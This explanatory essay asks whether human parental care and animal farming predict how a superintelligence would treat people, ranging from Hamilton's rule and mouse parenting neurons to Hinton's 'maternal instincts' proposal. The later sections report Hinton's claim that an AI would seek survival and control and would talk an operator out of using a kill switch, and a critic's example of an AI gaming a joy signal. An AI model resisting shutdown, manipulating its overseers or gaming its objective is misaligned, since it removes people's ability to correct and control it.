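# Parental care and the human treatment of animals as evidence about how a far stronger AI would treat people

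## What are the two records, and what could they show about AI?

People have great power over both their own infants and other animals, but they treat the two very differently. Parents feed, carry and guard an infant for years, and make sacrifices to do so. The same adults eat animals, clear the land where wild animals live and breed tame ones for human purposes. Writers on artificial intelligence cite both records as evidence about how an AI far more capable than humans would treat people, which nobody can yet observe.

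Parents of a young baby rarely sleep through the night. Verhoef, Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep and light ecologies of parents with young infants*, used motion sensors to track 18 parents of infants aged three to nine months for two weeks. The parents woke 2.5 times a night on average, and only 13.5% of nights passed without an interruption. They still slept about eight and a half hours in total, but their longest unbroken stretch averaged under six hours. The sample is small, and the sensors didn't record why parents woke, so some awakenings had nothing to do with the baby, but the general picture will be familiar to anyone who has lived with an infant. Parents provide this care even though the baby doesn't pay for it and can't force them to.

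The same parent may well eat bacon the next morning. Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017), in *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?*, ran an online survey that let 1,000 Oklahoma residents choose between a picture of how farms house pregnant sows and a blank page. About a third chose the blank page, although it got them through the survey no faster. Most of the people who said they would rather not know explained that they trusted farmers or had more important things to think about, and only about a third mentioned guilt. Bell and colleagues suspect that guilt matters more than these answers suggest, because respondents named it far more readily when explaining other people's reluctance.

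Disapproval extends well beyond the people who avoid thinking about how farm animals are treated. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* (2025), a survey of US adults, found that 85% considered battery cages for laying hens unacceptable and 84% said the same of gestation crates, the narrow stalls that hold pregnant sows. About 60% of the country's laying hens live in battery cages. Faunalytics does research for animal advocates and wanted evidence that lawyers could use, so its exact figures may be less reliable. But election results also suggest broad disapproval. Bell and colleagues observe that voters usually pass bans on livestock cages, although sales of cage-free eggs were still small when they wrote.

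Psychologists call this conflict between caring for animals and eating them the meat paradox. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* describes one explanation, from the psychologists Bastian and Loughnan, that people ease the discomfort by coming to believe that food animals have less of a mind, and so less capacity to suffer. Whatever the right explanation, the same person can sincerely care about weaker beings and take part in exploiting them on a vast scale.

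### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as the point at which it goes far beyond that. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher bar. Its superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The superiority has to extend across virtually all domains, so a program that beats everyone at Go does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues write that present models already exceed people in many respects but lack the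 required generality. They also stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because it would still face physical and mathematical limits.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value, and an AI is misaligned when they don't match. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI could therefore serve its developer faithfully and treat everybody else badly. An AI can also be misaligned without malice, since the glossary's definition covers any tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

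*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the leading companies have yet to find a clear method for training models to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and that it is increasingly hard to tell a misaligned AI from an aligned one with current tests. This is a large part of why precedents such as parental care and the treatment of animals attract attention. If developers could fix an AI's goals, its treatment of people would follow from that choice, and the habits of parents and farmers would be interesting mainly as a source of ideas. Because developers cannot, it makes sense to ask how strong agents tend to treat weak ones when nobody has decided this in advance.

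*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists four partial analogies for the moral relationship between a superintelligence and humanity: parents and children, humans and animals, humans and extraterrestrials, and ordinary humans and biologically enhanced ones. We have records of only the first two. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says the comparison with animals is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine".

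Adult humans have far greater mental ability than infants and animals, as well as more power, and a superintelligence would have both advantages over people. History has many other examples of unequal power. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions feudal lords who extracted tribute from serfs and governments that took from weaker subjects and neighbours. But lords had power over serfs because of arms, law and land, not because they were cleverer.

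AI could also be tested directly. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test", which would examine whether an AI can deal with agents weaker than itself and reason morally about them. Unlike studies of parents or farmers, this would provide evidence about AI itself. But an AI that treats simpler programs well while people supervise it might behave differently once people were the weaker party and could no longer intervene.

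### Protection, use and disregard

A strong agent can treat a weak one in three ways. Protection means acting for the weak one's good, as a father does when he straps a toddler into a car seat. Use means exploiting it, as a farmer does when he keeps hens for their eggs. Disregard means harming it as a side effect of other aims, as a driver does when insects die against the windscreen. The driver doesn't want to kill them and gains nothing by it.

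*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* notes that people mix care and exploitation in their dealings with animals, which include domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption. A dairy farmer who calls the vet to a sick cow helps her, but if the farmer sends her to slaughter when her milk declines, the vet's visit was part of using her. One way to sort such cases is to ask what happens to the weaker party when it stops being useful or becomes expensive. Most infants are expensive and of no practical use from birth, and their parents look after them anyway.

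An AI could endanger people by using them or by disregarding them, and the dangers differ. A strong agent that uses a weak one has a reason to keep it alive, and sometimes to breed it in enormous numbers, since an egg farm needs living hens. An AI that wanted nothing from people would have no such reason, and no motive to confine them, but it might still take the land, energy or materials they depend on. The history of livestock is the closer comparison for an AI that uses people, and the history of wild animals for one that disregards them.

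### What a precedent can establish

People who cite parents or factory farms in arguments about AI may be making any of three inferences, and they do not always specify which. A single precedent can show that something is possible, without showing that it is likely. Precedents can also be evidence of how often the strong protect the weak. Or they can reveal what causes the strong to protect the weak, so that one can ask whether the same causes would be present in an AI.

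Suppose a naturalist has only seen one kind of bird, the pigeon. A single pigeon in flight proves that an animal heavier than air can fly. The naturalist would learn almost nothing from a million more pigeons about what share of bird species can fly, because they all inherited their wings from the same ancestors, and the first ostrich would be a surprise. But a naturalist who had worked out how a pigeon's flight depends on its wing area, muscle and weight could predict from looking at an ostrich that it can't fly.

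Humans are in the position of the pigeon. There are billions of parents and billions of meat eaters, but they belong to one species with one evolutionary history. Statisticians have a formula for the information lost in such a case. Let *n* be the number of individuals observed, all from one group, and let ρ (between 0 and 1) be the correlation between members of the same group. For the purpose of estimating an average across groups, the *n* observations are worth only

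*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher. With ρ at 0.5, a million parents count for about two independent cases; with ρ at 0.1, for about ten. Worse, nobody can estimate ρ from a single group. That would take a comparison between several kinds of highly capable agent, and only one kind is available. Other species that care for their young help somewhat, but natural selection shaped them as well, and developers do not build AI by natural selection.

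The rate at which the stronger party protects the weaker also depends on what is counted. The United States has more than 10 billion farmed animals, 99% of them on factory farms by Faunalytics' figures, and fewer than four million babies a year. Protected infants are well under 0.1% of the total if we count individuals, but half if we count types of relationship, with parent and infant as one type and farmer and livestock as the other. The records give no reason to prefer either method, and neither number is a sensible estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would protect people.

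Despite these difficulties, both records can serve as existence proofs, which only have to show that something is possible. Parental care shows that a far more capable agent can act reliably, for years, for the good of one that cannot reciprocate. Factory farming shows that capable agents can exploit weaker ones by the billion even when most of the capable agents disapprove of the methods. Both outcomes are therefore possible for minds of the human kind, but extending either one to a machine requires a further argument.

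To argue from a mechanism, a person has to name a cause, show that protection tends to fail where the cause is absent, and show that an AI would have it or lack it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues this way. It grants that the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, but argues that its motives matter less than its circumstances. If unrestrained predation makes people flee, the AI's future income falls, so it does better to take some of what they produce and leave the rest. People can also threaten to produce only enough for their own subsistence, which makes predation unprofitable.

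Laying out the argument this way also shows where it could fail. The threat to stop producing works only while people make something that the AI wants and cannot get more easily without them. A caged hen has no such leverage, because she cannot leave or decide to withhold her eggs. Whether people facing a superintelligence would be more like the serf or the hen depends on what the AI needs and what options humans have left. We can at least investigate those questions, whereas a count of how often the strong have preyed on the weak gives us nothing comparable to investigate.

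Two differences between AI and humans affect any argument of this sort. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy an AI exactly, including its memories, and that such advantages could expose AI systems to evolutionary pressures very unlike those on humans. A being that reproduces by copying its adult self never has helpless young, so it has no obvious reason to evolve tenderness towards them. The second difference could make protection more likely, because people build and train AI, whereas infants did not design their parents and animals did not design humans. Even if a cause of protection would not arise in an AI by itself, developers might be able to build it in, if they knew what it was and had a reliable way to do so.

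### The pessimistic and the optimistic reading

On the pessimistic reading, humans are the only species known to have become far more intelligent than all others, and other animals have mostly fared badly wherever people wanted their bodies or their land, despite widespread sympathy for them. A superintelligence would be to people roughly what people are to animals, a comparison the novelist Samuel Butler made in 1863, using horses and dogs.

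On the optimistic reading, parents show that a far more capable being can care for a helpless one night after night without payment. If researchers can find out what produces that devotion and build it into AI, a superintelligence might look after people for their own sake. This is the hope behind AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts (Fortune, 2025).

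## Why do parents protect helpless infants, and when do they fail to?

Biologists have a theory of why natural selection produced parental devotion, and in mice they can switch parts of it on and off. The same research helps explain why parents sometimes neglect or kill their young.

### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection can favor a gene that makes an animal give up food or safety for another, even if that animal leaves fewer offspring as a result, when the sacrifice helps relatives that carry copies of the same gene. The British biologist William Hamilton (1964) explained this in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* by counting the copies of a gene that relatives carry as well.

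Suppose a rare gene makes its carrier help a relative. The help costs the carrier *C* future offspring and allows the relative to have *B* extra ones. Each of the carrier's lost offspring had a one-half chance of inheriting the gene, so the help removes *C*/2 copies from the next generation. The relative has the same gene from a shared ancestor with probability *r*, which biologists call relatedness, and would pass it to half of the extra offspring. The help therefore adds *rB*/2 copies. The gene spreads if it adds more copies than it removes, which happens when

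*rB* > *C*.

This is Hamilton's rule. Hamilton's own derivation covers many kinds of relatives at once and is an approximation that works best when selection is slow.

A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so *r* is 1/2. Second cousins share two great-grandparents. Each great-grandparent links them through six parent-child steps, and a gene has a one-half chance of being passed on at each step, so *r* is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/32. Suppose a person can give up one future offspring so that a relative will have four more. If the relative is the person's child, *rB* is 2, which exceeds the one offspring given up, so selection favours the sacrifice. If the relative is a second cousin, *rB* is only 0.125, so selection opposes it. Selection would favour the same sacrifice for a second cousin only if the cousin gained more than 32 offspring, compared with more than two for a child.

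Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two random members of the population, so it is about zero for strangers, even though all humans share more than 99% of their DNA. A common objection is that this shared DNA should lead selection to favour kindness to everybody, but a gene that everybody already carries cannot become more common.

Full siblings are as closely related as parents and children. Hamilton wrote that the parent's relationship to its offspring is special only in its closeness and "a certain fundamental asymmetry". The asymmetry helps to explain why care goes mostly from parent to offspring. Milk can save an infant's life at a moderate loss to the mother, whereas a newborn can do almost nothing for her. An infant's helplessness makes *B* large, but *B* is multiplied by *r*, which is about zero for a stranger, so under this rule a stranger's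 helplessness does not favor care.

Gorrell and colleagues (2010) tested the rule on wild red squirrels in the Yukon, where females occasionally adopt orphans. They estimated the harm to the adopter's litter (*C*) from the fall in a litter's chance of survival when it grew by one pup, and the benefit to the orphan (*B*) from its improved chance of survival. Females adopted related orphans when *rB* exceeded *C*, and never when it fell short. Adoptions were rare, so the test rests on few cases, but biologists can seldom measure all three quantities in the wild.

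Parents respond to cues that have usually accompanied relatedness, rather than calculating relatedness itself. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (Hamilton, 1964) collects examples from birds. Herring gulls accept a strange chick in the first two or three days after their own chicks hatch, but drive strangers away by the end of the first week, when chicks have begun to wander between nests. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days. Noddies, terns that nest in trees, never learn to recognise theirs, and their chicks have little opportunity to get mixed up.

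### Parent-offspring conflict

In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), the American biologist Robert Trivers used Hamilton's reasoning to show that even a devoted mother and her infant should disagree about how much care the infant gets. Here *B* is the benefit to an infant of another month of nursing, and *C* is the resulting loss to siblings its mother could have later. The mother is equally related to all her offspring, so selection favours nursing as long as *B* exceeds *C*. The infant is related to itself by 1 but to a full sibling by only 1/2, so selection favours infants that keep demanding milk until *C* reaches 2*B*.

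Between those limits, when *C* is more than *B* but less than 2*B*, the infant seeks care that the mother has evolved to refuse. Say the extra month raises the infant's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The mother should stop once it lowers her later offspring's chances of survival by more than 10 points in total, while the infant should keep seeking care until that loss reaches 20. If the later siblings will have a different father, the infant's relatedness to them is 1/4, and the infant should keep seeking care until the loss reaches 40.

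Early on, milk is worth so much to the infant that both mother and infant should favour nursing, and once the young animal can feed itself, both should favour stopping. Trivers expected conflict in the period between, and many mammals do quarrel over weaning. Those quarrels fit his theory, but they do not show that the conflict starts and ends exactly when it predicts, because *B* and *C* are hard to measure. The theory does imply that parents did not evolve to give a child everything that would be good for it.

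### Hormones, crying and the baby schema

In most mammals, pregnancy prepares the mother's brain for care before her young are born. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews the evidence, most of it from rodents. Progesterone and oestradiol rise steeply as pregnancy advances, and by its last days female mice are as attentive to pups as mothers are. The order of the hormones matters. Rats without ovaries respond to lower doses of oestradiol if they have first had progesterone for 4 to 10 days, and mice start to behave maternally within hours of receiving oestradiol after progesterone is withdrawn.

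At birth the mother's brain releases oxytocin, a hormone that also drives contractions. In rodents, oxytocin matters more for starting care than for keeping it going, though popular accounts treat it as the source of maternal love. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slow to begin looking after pups, but once they begin, their deficits are subtle. Prolactin, the hormone of milk production, has a more lasting role. When researchers deleted its receptor from the medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the brain, mothers could still produce milk but no longer cared for their young.

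Fathers' hormones change too. According to *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*, prolactin acts on the same brain area in male mice, and deleting its receptor there reduces paternal care. In humans, Gettler and colleagues (2011) followed 624 young men in the Philippines for more than four years and found that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers. It was lowest in the men who spent the most time on childcare.

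None of these hormonal changes is necessary for maternal care. Virgin female rats will eventually retrieve and lick pups if researchers keep placing pups with them, even if their ovaries or pituitary gland have been removed. Virgin female mice learn to retrieve pups faster when they share a cage with an experienced mother, partly by watching her and partly because she herds them towards the nest.

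Infants do a lot to attract care. Mouse pups give ultrasonic distress calls, and a pathway through the mother's thalamus carries the signal to the neurons that release oxytocin. Smell and touch also matter. A mother rat deprived of one sense copes well, but losing two or more seriously impairs her care. Contact with pups can also be intensely rewarding. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which female rats pressed a lever for access to pups, sometimes more often than rats in the same set-up pressed it for cocaine.

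An infant's cry is unpleasant to hear, and it does not always bring help. Virgin female mice can find pups' distress calls aversive. In human infants, crying peaks at about five or six weeks, and Barr and colleagues (2006) found that hospital admissions for shaken babies in California followed a similar curve, peaking some weeks later. The timing suggests that crying, which normally brings a parent to help, also triggers some of this abuse.

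Adults also respond to a baby's appearance. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that they respond to a set of features he called the baby schema, including a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks. Glocker and colleagues (2009) tested this by digitally altering photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features. Adults rated the exaggerated faces as cuter and said they felt more inclined to look after those babies. In a companion brain-scanning study, the exaggerated faces produced more activity in a reward area of the brain in women who had never had children. These viewers were not related to the babies, so the cue evidently works on people who are not the parents, and it also works when the face is a puppy's.

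### Switching care on and off in mice

A virgin male laboratory mouse usually attacks pups, but a few weeks after mating he will groom them and carry them back to the nest. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tracked this change in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*. Males still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. At 17 to 20 days, just before the birth, none attacked and half cared for the pups. By 25 to 27 days, all did.

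Males seem to have the capacity for care before they mate. Wu and colleagues tested virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects chemical signals from other animals. These males attacked pups far less, and many looked after them instead. In a normal virgin male, signals from the pup apparently trigger aggression while the circuits for care stay inactive.

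To find those circuits, the researchers looked for brain cells that became active during parenting. Many were in the medial preoptic area and produced galanin, a small signalling molecule. The researchers then injected a virus that made these neurons produce a diphtheria toxin, which killed about 60% of them on average. Only 2 of the 14 males that lost more than half of these neurons showed paternal behaviour three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that received the same injection but lacked the added gene that switches the toxin on. With similar losses, most mothers stopped retrieving their pups, and virgin females, which normally look after pups, often attacked them. Destroying about 70% of a different type of neuron in the same area had no effect on parenting, so cell loss in that area does not by itself explain the impaired care.

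Wu and colleagues also did the reverse. They made the galanin neurons of virgin males sensitive to light and switched on a blue light whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 with it, when they also groomed the pups at length. Only six animals took part, but the contrast within each animal is hard to explain unless activating the neurons caused it. Grooming was the only parental behaviour the light produced.

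*Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) helps to explain why. It found that the galanin neurons form largely separate groups, which connect to different parts of the brain. Stimulating the connection to a midbrain region that controls movement made mice groom pups more and stopped males from attacking. Stimulating the connection to a reward region made mice climb a barrier more often to reach pups but did not change what they did when they got there, and virgin males still attacked. At least in mice, then, an animal can be eager to be near an infant without being disposed to treat it well.

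Later work has found more of the mechanism that switches animals between caring for infants and attacking them. Jamieson and Kohl describe neurons in a neighbouring brain region that promote attacks on infants in both sexes. These neurons and the care-promoting neurons inhibit each other, and reproductive state shifts the balance between them. Pregnancy hormones act directly on the galanin neurons. When researchers removed the receptor for either oestradiol or progesterone from those cells alone, pregnancy no longer made female mice more parental.

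Hunger and stress can weaken parental care. Food deprivation can lead virgin female mice to neglect or attack pups, because neurons that signal hunger inhibit the medial preoptic area. Females that have already spent time with pups do not become aggressive when hungry, and mothers are unusually resistant to stress. A mother mouse facing a threat tends to run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety. Human parents probably share some of this brain circuitry, since damage to the same area also disrupts care in sheep and marmosets, but nobody has done comparable experiments on people. Human brain scans show which areas respond to a baby, but not whether those areas cause care.

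### Infanticide in other mammals

Attacks on infants also occur in many mammals other than laboratory mice. The zoologist Dieter Lukas and the behavioural ecologist Elise Huchard, whose work Smithsonian Magazine reported, gathered field observations of 260 mammal species and found infanticide by males in 119 (46%). They counted only confirmed killings, so they may have missed infanticide in some of the other 141 species. The 260 species were also not a random sample of mammals, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how widespread the behaviour is.

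In the 1970s, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy proposed the leading explanation for why males kill infants, after studying langur monkeys at Abu in India. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates* recounts how nursing infants disappeared soon after a new male took over a troop. Hrdy or a local informant saw a few of the killings, and Hrdy inferred the rest. A nursing mother is usually infertile, so a male who kills her infant can father his own sooner, which matters if another male may soon depose him. Comparisons between species fit this explanation, since infanticide is common where a few dominant males father most of the young but hold their position only briefly, according to *Strategies, costs and counter-strategies to sexual coercion*. Male lions that take over a pride, for example, often kill the cubs of the males they ousted.

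*A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free-Ranging Dog* cites a second survey by Lukas and Huchard, which found that females kill infants too, in 89 of 289 mammal species. The most likely motive was to remove competitors for resources that the killer's own offspring needed. Living among close relatives did not reliably protect the young, presumably because relatives who live together compete for food and space. Most of these killings, by males and females alike, fit Hamilton's rule reasonably well, since the killer gains and the victim is seldom its own offspring.

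### Abandonment and neglect by human parents

Human parents sometimes kill or abandon their own children. In the 1980s, the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson examined ethnographic records from 60 societies. The records for 35 of them described the circumstances in which people killed infants or considered it acceptable. The most common reasons were that the infant was deformed or very ill, that the mother could not raise it because she had twins, an older child still nursing or no support, and that the mother's partner was not the father. Because these were ethnographers' reports about customs, we cannot use them to estimate how many infants died.

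Abandonment is better documented. In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy drew on baptismal registers from Florence, where parents could leave babies at a foundling home, the Innocenti. At least 12% of all babies baptized there between 1500 and 1700 had been abandoned, and 43% in the worst years of the 1840s. Two-thirds of the 15,000 babies left at the Innocenti between 1755 and 1773 died before their first birthday. Some of these babies came from the surrounding countryside, which inflates the percentages, and many parents may have believed that the home offered a better chance than they could. Even so, far too many babies were abandoned for a few disturbed individuals to be the explanation.

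Hrdy concluded that a human mother's commitment depends on her circumstances, above all on how much help she can expect. Human children need food from others for well over a decade, and a mother commonly has several dependent children at once. More of her children may survive if she gives up one infant than if she tries to keep them all, so selection could have favoured mothers whose attachment to a newborn forms gradually and depends on their prospects. But a mother may also abandon a baby simply because she has no food, and historical records are seldom enough to distinguish an evolved response from necessity.

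Selective neglect raises the same problem. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes interviewed women in a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil who had lost more than three children on average. In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), she described mothers who withheld care from babies they judged too weak to live and showed little grief when those babies died. Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who also worked in the region, had disputed earlier versions of this account in 1988. They found mothers who went to great lengths to get treatment but faced long queues, high costs and dismissive clinics, and they thought outsiders had mistaken religious restraint in mourning for indifference. In both accounts, the mothers of the babies who died lacked money and reliable medical help.

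### The dispute over stepchildren

If relatedness matters to human parents, stepchildren should be at greater risk than genetic children. Daly and Wilson tested this using Canadian police records from 1974 to 1990. They found that stepfathers beat children under five to death at a rate of about 320 per million a year, more than 100 times the rate for genetic fathers, which was fewer than 3 per million. The census did not record how many young children lived with stepfathers, so they estimated this from household surveys. Because the number is small, an error in it would change the ratio a great deal. Even at the Canadian rate, more than 99.9% of young stepchildren are not killed this way in a given year.

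Later researchers found smaller differences. Temrin and colleagues (2000) reported no excess risk to stepchildren in Sweden, but Daly and Wilson replied that the study had not allowed for age. Stepchildren tend to be older, while the youngest children are the most likely victims, and Daly and Wilson found an excess risk when they compared children of the same age. Nobes and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with British data and found that the risk was about 16 times higher for young stepchildren. This fell to about 6 times after they allowed for the fathers' ages, because stepfathers of small children are often very young men, who are more violent on average. They found no extra risk for children over four.

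Even a sixfold difference does not show that the lack of a genetic tie is the cause, because stepfamilies also differ from other families in poverty, previous conflict and how long the man has known the child. Adoptive parents usually have no genetic tie to the child either, yet Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found more maltreatment in Dutch families with a stepparent but not in adoptive families. Adoptive parents have asked for a child and passed an agency's checks, whereas a stepfather may have wanted only a relationship with the mother. The comparison suggests that a willing commitment can make up for the lack of relatedness, although screening must account for some of the difference.

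### Fathers, helpers and adoption

In most mammal species, only the mother regularly cares for the young. Jamieson and Kohl report that males contribute in only 3–5% of species. Individuals other than the parents provide care, called alloparental care, in 30–50% of species, but they do so regularly mainly in the 10–20% that breed cooperatively, where group members help raise one another's young.

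Humans are cooperative breeders. Among the Efe, foragers in the Congo basin, Tronick and colleagues (1987) found that people other than the mother held or looked after four-month-old babies about 60% of the time. Sear and Mace (2008) reviewed studies of child survival in 45 populations, mostly without modern medicine. In every population for which they had enough data, at least one relative besides the mother improved a child's chances of survival. Maternal grandmothers usually helped, but only about a third of the studies found any benefit from a father's presence.

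Hamilton's rule easily explains why grandmothers care for their grandchildren. A woman past childbearing has no future offspring to lose, so *C* is close to zero and even a modest *r* is enough to favor helping. Hamilton expected animals in this position to behave entirely altruistically. Consistent with this, killer whale and Asian elephant calves survive better when a grandmother is around.

Adoption is harder to explain. It used to be common in many Pacific island societies, where the anthropologist Joan Silk (1980) found that families mostly adopted relatives, as the theory predicts. Adoption by strangers in modern countries does not fit the theory. The sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell (2007) used a large American survey of young schoolchildren and found that couples who had adopted gave their children about as much time, money and attention as couples raising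 their genetic children. The adoptive couples' higher incomes explained part of this, but nothing suggests that they invested less because the children were adopted.

Some animals even adopt infants of other species. Wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil raised an infant marmoset (Izar et al., 2006), and a bottlenose dolphin in French Polynesia cared for a melon-headed whale calf alongside her own (Carzon et al., 2019).

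William Hamilton thought such cases were either misunderstandings or "a biological error", a rare response to an unusual situation. If the baby in front of an adult was nearly always a relative for most of evolutionary history, there would have been little selection for adults to check. On this view, a dolphin that cares for an orphaned whale calf is showing a response that evolved for related young. Hamilton admitted that emperor penguins were hard to explain this way, because observers had reported that penguins that lost a chick were very eager to foster another. He suggested that the birds might need a chick in the brood pouch for some bodily reason, or that the whole flock might be related.

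Human adoption is harder to describe as an error, because a couple who adopt through an agency know that the child is not their genetic offspring. Helping also doesn't always depend on kinship, since helpers can benefit from practice, from favours in return or from living in a larger group. Jamieson and Kohl cite recent work in mice which found that the neurons active in parenting partly overlap with those active when a mouse helps another adult. They think this supports an old hypothesis that kindness towards adults grew out of parental care.

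Adoptive parents plainly care about the child, and calling adoption an error is only a claim about why the capacity for care evolved. Selection for spreading genes produced people who love particular children, and they can love a child who carries none of their genes.

That love is real, but it depends on circumstances, many of which researchers have identified. Care is more likely when hormones or practice have prepared the adult, when food and help are available, and when the infant does not hinder the adult's own reproduction. An infant's weakness is not enough by itself. A male mouse that attacks a pup while he is a virgin will groom an equally helpless one a month later, because he has changed.

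## Could an AI be given maternal instincts, and would they protect us?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to make a superintelligence care about people as a mother cares about her baby. Critics object that the comparison is false, that machines cannot care, and that people should not want an AI to mother them. Researchers have done little work on building such a drive, and the most detailed attempt so far is a small simulation about glasses of water.

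### Hinton's proposal

Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, as Egan reported for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton expected any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. He said technology companies would fail in their hope of keeping such systems submissive, because the AI would be much smarter than people and would find ways around them. He wanted developers to build in "maternal instincts" instead, saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He admitted that he did not know how to do this.

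His argument has three steps:

1. People will not be able to keep control of an AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
2. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which works because evolution made the mother care.
3. An AI that cared about people in this way would not want to remove its care, even if it could rewrite its own code.

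Hinton gave a fuller version in an interview later that year, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said the leaders of technology companies picture AI as a brilliant executive assistant who does the work while they take the credit. He thought people should instead accept that they will be the babies. A mother, he said, can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she cares about it whatever the baby's abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes his answer when he was asked in Toronto that November whether work on the proposal had begun. He started with "Not really" and went on to say of AI, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself."

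Hinton kept returning to the idea in 2026. Boran (2026) quotes him as saying that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". In a September interview with the *Atlantic*, summarised in Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), he said that present AI systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not human well-being. In October he told the Starmus science festival in Tenerife that developers should make AI systems really care about people, and warned a newspaper there that otherwise "we're toast". Three days later he gave the Gödel Lecture in Vienna. TU Wien Informatics had promised a new way to frame coexistence with superintelligence in *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), and according to Balogh he again proposed that the machine should relate to people as a mother does to her child.

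He does not rely on maternal care alone. That same month, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

### Would human control fail?

Hinton expects control to fail mainly because a superintelligence would be very persuasive. He told TMTPost that a kill switch would not work, because the AI would only have to talk to the person in charge of the switch. It could explain that without the AI, the electricity would stop and people would starve. This argument is weaker against a switch that needs no operator, such as a timer that cuts the power. But if hospitals and power stations had come to depend on the AI, the warning would be true, and a sensible operator would hesitate without being tricked.

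Making an AI care about people is also a kind of control, since somebody has to shape its motives during training. The leading companies have no reliable way to do that yet, and if they found one, they could presumably use it to make an AI obedient too. Hinton might answer that an obedient AI with aims of its own has a reason to look for a way out. An AI that cared about people above all would have no such reason, but neither would one that wanted above all to obey. The choice between care and obedience then depends on which is easier to instil and which does less damage if developers get it slightly wrong, and there is hardly any evidence on either point.

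Hinton also criticizes the idea of alignment because people disagree. He told TMTPost that asking an AI to align with human values is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles. His own proposal has the same difficulty. A superintelligent mother would have eight billion children, many of whom want incompatible things, and she could love them all without knowing whose side to take in a war.

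Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people can stay in charge. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he called Hinton's idea "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". LeCun's version is "objective-driven AI", which is built so that it can only pursue objectives people have set, within built-in guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the most important guardrails and added simple ones, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to instincts, and suggested that people's urge to look after helpless animals may be a side effect of the drive to look after children.

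In a 2022 paper, LeCun described how this might work. The AI uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each possible plan, and a cost module scores the predictions. The AI carries out the plan with the lowest cost. Designers permanently fix the part of the cost module that contains the basic drives. To produce empathy, for example, LeCun suggested a drive that lowers the cost when the AI perceives joy in nearby humans.

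The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design leaves the main difficulty open, because someone must still decide what the hard-wired drives should be. In the joy example, a system driven to perceive joy could make people's lives better, but it could also drug them or surround itself with people who have learned to smile at it. A powerful AI would find many such shortcuts, and its designers would have to exclude them all in advance.

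Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax and was briefly interim head of OpenAI, said at Ai4 that forming collaborative relationships with AI would be smarter than trying to instil human values in it. That may work while each side has something to offer the other, but Hinton worries about a time when the AI no longer needs people.

### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby can get its mother out of bed several times a night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it sees a doctor. When their interests diverge, as they do over weaning, the mother often gets her way. Hinton, who uses the mother and baby to illustrate how AI could be made safe, also used the imbalance between adults and children to illustrate the danger. He warned at Ai4 that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy.

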